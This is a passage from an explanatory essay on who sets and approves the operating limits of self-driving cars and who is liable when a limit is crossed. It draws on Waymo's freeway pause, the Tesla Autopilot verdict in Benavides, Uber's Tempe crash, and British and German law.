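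**Waymo's response and current status.** Waymo said that the US 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the department to resume freeway driving. It also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so Waymo chose to pause there, though the pause is also the interim measure in its federal recall. The department has given no date for a decision, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on the recall remedy.

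### Who decides inside Waymo

Waymo can also restrict its cars without waiting for the state, as it did in May. According to its recall filings, its Field Safety Committee reviews possible defects, and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

Their decisions have legal consequences, because an American manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of the company itself determining that the defect exists. Waymo reported the school bus fault more than five weeks after its engineers found the cause, and about three weeks after it finished updating the fleet. NHTSA can open an investigation before the company reports a defect, and California requires a copy of the report on the day the company files it. But until the company files, both regulators may have to work without its explanation.

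An internal board can see the records of every car, and the company can change its maps the same day. No regulator can match these advantages, but the board works for a company that earns money from the service the board may have to stop. Waymo was slow to stop freeway trips in the autumn. It may simply have trusted its latest software update, so the delay doesn't prove that revenue influenced the decision. But until the DMV acted, a board inside the company was the only check on that trust.

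### How other authorities divide the decision

**United States federal law** lets manufacturers set the ODD. They certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not the conditions in which an automated driving system may drive. NHTSA approves nothing in advance. It can order a recall if a defect emerges, although companies usually file one themselves, as Waymo did twice in November 2026. A recall is based on evidence from real driving, so the public has already been exposed to the fault by then. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have required safety assessments from manufacturers and stopped states from regulating the design of automated driving systems. The Senate did not pass it, and later bills have revived the idea.

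Under 2021 amendments to **Germany's** Road Traffic Act, the federal motor transport authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state separately approves each operating area. The state-level authority assesses whether the vehicle suits those particular roads, which California largely does not do when it issues a permit for "all roadway types".

German law also requires a car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car may then suggest a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. California leaves this decision to software, but the German supervisor can make the same kind of mistake as the remote assistant in Austin. Makers also cannot change the Act's rule that, when harm is unavoidable, the system must put protecting human life first and may not weigh people by personal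 characteristics.

In **Great Britain**, a minister decides. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises vehicles and must publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act treats a vehicle as driving legally if it has "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. This is more explicit than California's certification in accepting that cars will sometimes break rules by mistake, and it makes a public official accountable for the acceptable rate. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

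**The United Nations** rules of June 2026 have one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own. Under the first version, a national authority examines the maker's safety case and audits how the company manages safety. Other participating countries then generally recognise the approval, but each still controls its own traffic law and can refuse to allow driverless services. Such regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so the new one will probably start to apply in 2027.

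| | Who proposes the limit | Who approves it before use | How an authority can tighten it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The maker | The DMV | Restrict the permit, at once if there is an imminent hazard |
| **US federal law** | The maker | Nobody | Order a recall |
| **Germany** | The maker for the vehicle, the operator for the area | The KBA and a state authority | Withdraw or restrict either approval |
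| **Great Britain** | The company seeking authorisation | The transport secretary | Change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| **UN regulation** | The maker | One national authority, for many countries | Withdraw the approval, or use national traffic law |

In every row, the maker proposes the vehicle's limits. The systems differ mainly in whether anyone else has to agree to them before the public encounters the vehicle.

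### The case for the maker

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, says in its guidance on describing operational design domains (ODDs) that manufacturers and developers should define them. Its members have a stake in that conclusion, but the argument for it is strong.

The maker knows its system best, because it has the test results, the sensor specifications and the records of near misses. An authority that set the limit itself would have to guess the car's detection range in spray, or ask the company. It would probably fall back on limits it could check on a map. California's ban on heavy driverless trucks on most slow local roads is one such limit. It is easy to enforce, but it applies to these trucks however well they drive.

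Requiring permission for every change might also lead a company to put off a useful one. Waymo tightened its flood limits on the day a car drove into the water, while the DMV allows itself 30 business days just to tell a company whether its application is complete.

A manufacturer that sets its own limits also finds it harder to blame someone else when a limit turns out to be wrong. If the state had set the maximum depth of water a car may drive through, the company could say it had followed the state's figure.

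These arguments support letting the maker propose the limit and tighten it quickly, but they offer much weaker support for letting the maker make the final decision. The maker may also understand the system better than anyone else and still understand it poorly, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

### The case against the maker

Setting a limit involves estimating a risk and then deciding whether it is acceptable. The maker has the expertise to estimate the risk, but it has no special standing to decide what risk a road worker should accept, and it profits from a looser limit.

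Suppose a week of freeway service is worth 10 units to the company and 5 to its passengers, and the expected harm to people outside the cars is 30. The service should stop, because the harm exceeds the combined benefit of 15. But if the company expects to bear only 20% of the harm, through compensation and lost business, it expects to lose 6 and gain 10, so it continues. It would stop voluntarily only if it expected to bear more than a third of the harm.

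In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later. The case gives other companies good reason to be careful, but it is a poor argument for letting them set their own limits, because the deterrent came from a regulator with the power to suspend permits. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which shows how much regulators depend on what manufacturers tell them.

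Companies can reply that regulators are biased too. People blame officials for a crash they could have prevented, but seldom for one that happened because they kept a safer car off the road. Waymo's passengers now take longer trips on surface streets or drive themselves on the freeway, and the department's finding includes no estimate of how that affects the number of injuries. Waymo's crash record is relevant, but in January 2026 the company said the human benchmarks on its safety site covered surface streets. If its later figures use the same benchmarks, they are little help in judging whether its freeway driving is safer than a person's.

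It seems best for makers to propose limits and for a public authority to approve them, with either able to tighten them immediately. California comes close, but it approves only the outer boundary. It could also require companies to register the working limits they rely on for safety, such as the weather in which they keep cars off fast roads, and to notify the department before relaxing one. Companies could still tighten their limits during a storm, and the department would at least know which limits safety depended on.

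### What cities, road workers and residents can do

Cities in California have little control over where robotaxis drive. A company must notify local authorities of its ODD, the roads it will use, its hours and its starting date, but it doesn't need their consent. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid driverless service in San Francisco over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials. The next year the legislature partly addressed the city's concern by creating the emergency geofence, which lets a fire crew keep robotaxis off a street during a fire. The state still decides where they can drive at other times.

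British cities will have more power, because under the 2024 Act a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. This gives residents an elected or publicly accountable body to complain to, but a company that needs dozens of consents may end up with a patchwork of service areas unrelated to what its cars can handle.

California residents can comment on the DMV's draft rules, and the DMV held three rounds of comments on the new ones between April 2025 and February 2026. The comments that changed the text often came from companies. The DMV credits the industry with changes to the definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants, and it dropped a plan to make truck companies list their routes because they objected. Companies can afford lawyers to read hundreds of pages of draft rules, and most residents probably never knew the drafts existed.

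Anyone may also protest to the CPUC within 20 days when Waymo files a letter like its January 2026 one, but the protest must give grounds and supporting facts or legal arguments. That letter asked the CPUC to approve a passenger safety plan. The DMV had approved the wider ODD two months earlier, so a resident who objected to cars driving in heavy rain would have been writing to the wrong agency after the decision had been made.

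The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued several state agencies in August 2026 over the self-driving truck rules (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). Such a suit can delay or overturn a rule, but it doesn't give road crews control over the cars approaching their work zones.

Road crews face the most direct risk from a car entering a closed lane, but they have the least say in setting the limits. The emergency geofence may not help them, because the rules define an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence, and crews plan most lane closures in advance. Companies must have a process for updating their maps, but they have to consider reliable public information only "when appropriate". The state could extend the two-minute duty to planned closures and let the crew chief send the message when the crew places the first cone, since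 companies already have the system for receiving it.

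## Who answers when a line is crossed

Suppose a driverless car enters a flooded dip, floats into a wall and injures a passenger. The water was 50 cm deep, and the car floats in about 45 cm. Any of three failures could have led to this:

- **The limit was in the wrong place.** The company allowed its cars to enter water up to 50 cm deep.
- **The car did not keep to its limit.** The company set the limit at 10 cm, but the software estimated the depth at 5 cm.
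- **A person took the car past its limit.** The car stopped at the water's edge, and a remote assistant told it to continue.

The crash looks the same in each case, but different people could have prevented it, and different records would show who they were.

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the wrong place | Whoever chose the limit and whoever approved it | The calculation and its assumed values, test results, earlier near misses, a signed approval |
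| Car did not keep to its limit | The engineers who built, tested and released the software | What the sensors detected, what the software concluded, the commands it gave, the software version |
| Person took the car past its limit | That person, and whoever designed the override and trained them | Pedal and steering data, the video and messages a remote assistant received, warnings, earlier misuse |

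Investigators cannot identify a badly chosen limit from a driving log alone, because the log shows a car doing what its designers intended. They also need documents written months or years earlier, and the company under investigation usually holds both the log and the documents. A crash can also involve several failures, as happened with Tesla's Autopilot.

### Tesla's limit in the owner's manual

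Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. It is a Level 2 system, so a person is still driving and has to watch the road. The owner's manual for the 2019 Model S tells drivers to use Autosteer, the part that steers, only on highways and limited-access roads, and to give the road their full attention. Tesla's software did not enforce the limit on road type, so drivers could also use Autosteer on ordinary two-lane roads.

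The danger was known by May 2016, when Joshua Brown died in Florida after his Model S, with Autopilot on, drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces the argument about Autopilot's operational design domain (ODD) back to his death. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in a later case.

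In March 2019 another Tesla driver, Jeremy Banner, died in a very similar crash in Florida. Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. The NTSB disagreed. In 2020 it listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor in Banner's death and repeated its recommendation.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can order a recall. According to Tesla, NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations in 2020. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that its name was misleading. In response, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The recall strengthened the warnings but did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into the remedy and counted 20 crashes since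 the recall.

Tesla's position fits SAE's J3016, which leaves the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system. But J3016 only describes how people and machines divide the work, and a company that knows some drivers do their part badly can still do something about it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after Banner's death, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit, rural two-lane road that pedestrians often use. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's speed setting, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

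McGee told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also knew that watching for stop signs was his job. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them as a geofence to keep Autopilot off roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

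Tesla (2025) argued, in a motion to overturn the verdict, that only one of the more than 70 models with driver-assistance systems in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its maker had more reason to restrict it. Tesla also said that a geofence did not suit a system that followed lane markings with cameras instead of relying on maps, and that it would have taken a useful safety feature away from careful drivers.

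These are reasonable points, but no one disputes that Autopilot's cruise control already capped the speed at 45 mph when the car was not on a highway or limited-access road. The software therefore had some way to distinguish the roads in the manual from other roads, and Tesla could presumably have used it to block Autosteer too, which weakens the technical argument. The cap was also a soft limit, since McGee could exceed it by pressing the accelerator while the car kept steering.

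In three months of ownership, McGee had been locked out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. The lockouts are the plaintiffs' best evidence on monitoring, because Tesla had recorded the misuse and did little about it. Tesla replied that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the monitor had no inattention to detect. That is a good defence of how the monitor worked that night, but it also shows that a sensor on the wheel cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road.

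The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. According to Tesla, the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. Tesla also said no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' argument that the car should have braked seems the weakest of the three, since braking for everything beside the road would cause many false stops.

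Causation was harder to establish than any of the alleged defects. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Florida law requires evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury. The missing geofence would meet that standard if making drivers steer for themselves would have prevented more than half of similar crashes, but no one knew the real share. The judge still sent the question to the jury, because an injury can have several causes and there was evidence that Autopilot had made drivers complacent.

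### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and that before the trial they had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million. According to DW, their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said after the verdict that Tesla had deliberately chosen not to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

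The division of fault does not show how much weight the jury gave each of the three alleged defects, so the 33% is not a measure of fault for the missing geofence alone. The division looks fair as a rough judgment on the whole case. McGee had the last and easiest chance to prevent the crash, but Tesla knew more about how people misused Autopilot and had two years' notice from the NTSB.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the company that month. They want the judgment reversed, or at least the punitive damages cut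 to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The cut would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

The punitive damages are the part of the verdict most likely to be overturned. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That argument is weak, since a company that is one-third at fault can still have behaved very badly. A better argument is that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a state appeals court found that the evidence in the Banner family's case did not meet this standard, and Tesla says the evidence in this case is essentially the same.

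The case also shows that holding a company to account can depend on crash records the company controls. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it had no further data, but an outside researcher later recovered some, according to Electrek. The judge had earlier rejected a claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Without the recovered data, the jury might not have known what the car had detected.

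A more recent crash looks closer to a pure override than McGee's. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot was on, and her family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee never pressed his more than a fifth of the way, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged in his car. A geofence would not have stopped the Texas driver from accelerating, so the case against Tesla probably has to rest on something else, such as whether the car should have checked that he meant to accelerate.

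### Tempe: the safety driver and the company

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, and a criminal case followed. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at a phone.

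The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 m away. With a half-second delay and firm braking of 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 42 m. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid false alarms, Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking, and it had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while the car drove itself. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one.

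The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain the reasoning in detail. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

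The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with only limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

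The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them, and had accepted a job that consisted of watching the road, so it was reasonable to blame Vasquez. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, as Uber could have known, and a second person or a camera that detected inattention would have helped. The criminal case dealt with Vasquez's failure to watch the road but not with the decisions by Uber that had made that failure likely.

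Remote assistants could easily be the next people to take the blame for failures they only partly control. One assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, but the company chose what question to ask, what video to show and how much authority a one-word answer had. Investigators should examine all three choices before deciding how much the assistant was at fault.

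### Naming the responsible party in advance

Legislators can reduce these disputes by deciding beforehand who answers for what. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most complete scheme. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine this company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. On journeys where nobody is ready to take over the driving, a licensed operator has further duties, such as responding to breakdowns.

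A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". The Act gives them immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, including speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. If they must take over, the car issues a "transition demand", and their immunity ends when the time allowed for responding runs out.

Suppose heavy rain takes a car out of its ODD on a motorway, and the car demands that the user-in-charge take over within ten seconds. The company answers for any speeding during those ten seconds, and the user answers for it afterwards, so the most important entry in the log is the time of the demand. The rule is clear, but it is fair only if ten seconds is enough for someone who was legally doing something else.

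The immunity would not have protected McGee, because it covers only systems that a minister has authorised as self-driving, and a British driver using a Level 2 system is still the driver. But the Act does make it an offence to market a Level 2 system in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. That addresses the overconfidence the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot's name and advertising.

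Under a British law from 2018, when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim can therefore be compensated before fault is settled, without having to prove that a limit was in the wrong place.

California uses a simpler tool, the notice of noncompliance. Police there had sometimes stopped driverless cars for traffic violations but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV could use it to support restricting the company's permit.

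Under the definitions in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a remote assistant gives advice but does not drive, so in a case like the one in Austin, the car would remain in autonomous mode and the notice would go to the company. If a remote driver had been steering, the car would not have been in autonomous mode, and the officer would presumably have had to cite the driver.

The notice is useful mainly when a car breaks a limit that is also a traffic rule. A car that drives into deep water may break its own design limit without committing a traffic violation, and a car that keeps to a badly chosen limit may cause a crash without breaking a traffic rule. In the United States, the main remedy for those cases is product liability.

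The judge in Benavides set out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The second test suits operating limits better, because few passengers have any expectation about how fast a robotaxi should drive on a wet road.

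Suppose a company sets its wet-road limit at 32 m/s instead of 25, and one of its cars hits a fallen branch. The lower limit would have cost the company and its passengers $2 million a year in longer trips. If it would have prevented one $12 million crash every four years, it would have avoided an average of $3 million of harm a year, and the higher limit looks unreasonable. If it would have prevented only one such crash every ten years, the average falls to $1.2 million, and the higher limit looks defensible. Courts rarely do this arithmetic so openly, but a company that did it before setting the limit could defend its choice much better than one that never considered a lower limit.

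### What remains untested

No appeals court has yet decided whether a maker must confine a system to its ODD, and Benavides may be settled before one does. In September 2026, Tesla settled another Autopilot case, over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, and avoided a jury trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements compensate families sooner but leave other companies unsure what the law requires.

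Benavides also concerned a car with a driver, who bore two-thirds of the blame. A driverless taxi has no one on board to take that share, so more of the blame will probably fall on the company. A remote assistant or a road authority that failed to publish a lane closure might bear some of it, but there is little case law on how much.

Florida juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, but a software update can change a robotaxi's limits years after it leaves the factory. The relevant date could be the day the company built the car, the day it released the software, or the day it learned that the limit was wrong. The European Union has partly answered this question in its new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software and holds makers liable for defects that their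 own updates introduce.

Britain's scheme is untested too. It is not yet fully in force, so no court has had to decide when a user-in-charge should have taken over.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that for certain machines nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias made the argument in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it.
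2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled.
3. For that behaviour, therefore, no person is responsible, and it would be unjust to blame one.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer disputed the first step in 2017, arguing that people can be responsible for harm they did not predict in detail if they knowingly created the risk of it. The owner of an aggressive dog, for example, can be responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) replied that there are several gaps, each needing its own remedy, because blaming someone, requiring an explanation from them and giving them a duty to prevent harm are different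 things. Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that technology creates a special gap, because people already hold one another responsible in many ways that do not require full control. John Danaher (2022), by contrast, argued that a gap can sometimes be welcome, when it spares people from blame for choices that had no good option.

Suppose the five named members of a company's safety committee approve a rule that lets its cars drive through water when the software estimates a depth below 10 cm. They have a test report showing that the software badly underestimates the depth once in 1,000 encounters. A year later, a car drives into half a metre of water and a passenger drowns.

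Matthias is right that nobody on the committee could have predicted this particular error, which came from a neural network that no one fully understands. But if the fleet encounters 2,000 flooded roads a year, the report implied about two such errors annually. The members accepted that rate when they signed, and they can be asked to justify it. Köhler and his colleagues have the better argument here, because the members controlled the limit, though not the network.

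Responsibility is harder to assign if the members never saw the rate. The engineer who ran the tests may have assumed that the committee would ask for it, while each member assumed that another had checked. Or the company may have updated the software since the approval, as happened before Waymo's school bus recall, so the report no longer described the cars on the road. Each person then has an excuse because the company failed to decide who had to check what, not because the system learns. The company can fix that by recording who approved each limit, for which software version and on what evidence. If an update could affect the evidence, the committee should review the limit again.

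Sometimes everyone acts carefully and the harm is still impossible to foresee. Nobody deserves blame then, just as nobody does when a brake part fails because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. The injured person still needs compensation, which an insurer or the company can pay without anyone being guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between kinds of gap is useful here because people may have to accept a gap in blame but need not accept gaps in explanation or compensation.

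A named committee also becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures it had little power to prevent, if its members can sign limits but cannot delay a launch or obtain the test data. Their responsibility should match their power, and an executive who overrules them should also have to sign.

### Should an approved limit protect the maker?

A company that kept to a state-approved limit can reasonably object if a jury later punishes it. It followed the rules, and the public had a say through the regulator. Without any protection, companies may also hesitate to introduce useful systems. The Chamber of Commerce makes a version of this argument for Tesla, but Tesla relied on industry standards and common practice, and no authority had approved where Autopilot could operate. Industry practice is a weaker defense than state approval, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution.

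Under American law, different kinds of approval already give makers different levels of protection from liability. Complying with a federal vehicle safety standard does not exempt a maker from ordinary liability. In Florida, complying with certain safety rules creates a presumption that a product is not defective, which the injured person can try to rebut. Makers of medical devices get the strongest protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's design, and noted that regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application.

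How much an approved limit protects a company should depend on how closely the authority examined it. By that measure, California's approval should not protect a company much, because the California DMV reviews only a description of the safety case and accepts that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. If staying inside an approved ODD were a complete defence, Waymo would be protected when its car drove into a flood, because its ODD includes all rain. Companies would have another reason to request a broad ODD.

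A company should not answer for harm caused by a limit that the authority imposes. For example, a state might order robotaxis to drive at no less than 60 mph on freeways, and a car might then hit a branch that it could have avoided at 50. The company would have had no power to lower that speed. The EU directive makes this exception for defects that result from complying with legal requirements.

When a company proposed a limit and the authority approved it, a rebuttable presumption in the company's favor seems about right. The presumption should apply only if the authority examined the particular risk with the relevant evidence. The company should lose it if it withheld information, or if it learned from its fleet that the limit was wrong and kept operating the vehicles. The presumption could reasonably protect a careful company from punitive damages, but it should not stop an injured road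 worker from recovering medical costs. The worker did not choose the limit, and the company earns money from the service and is better able to insure against a mistake in the limit.
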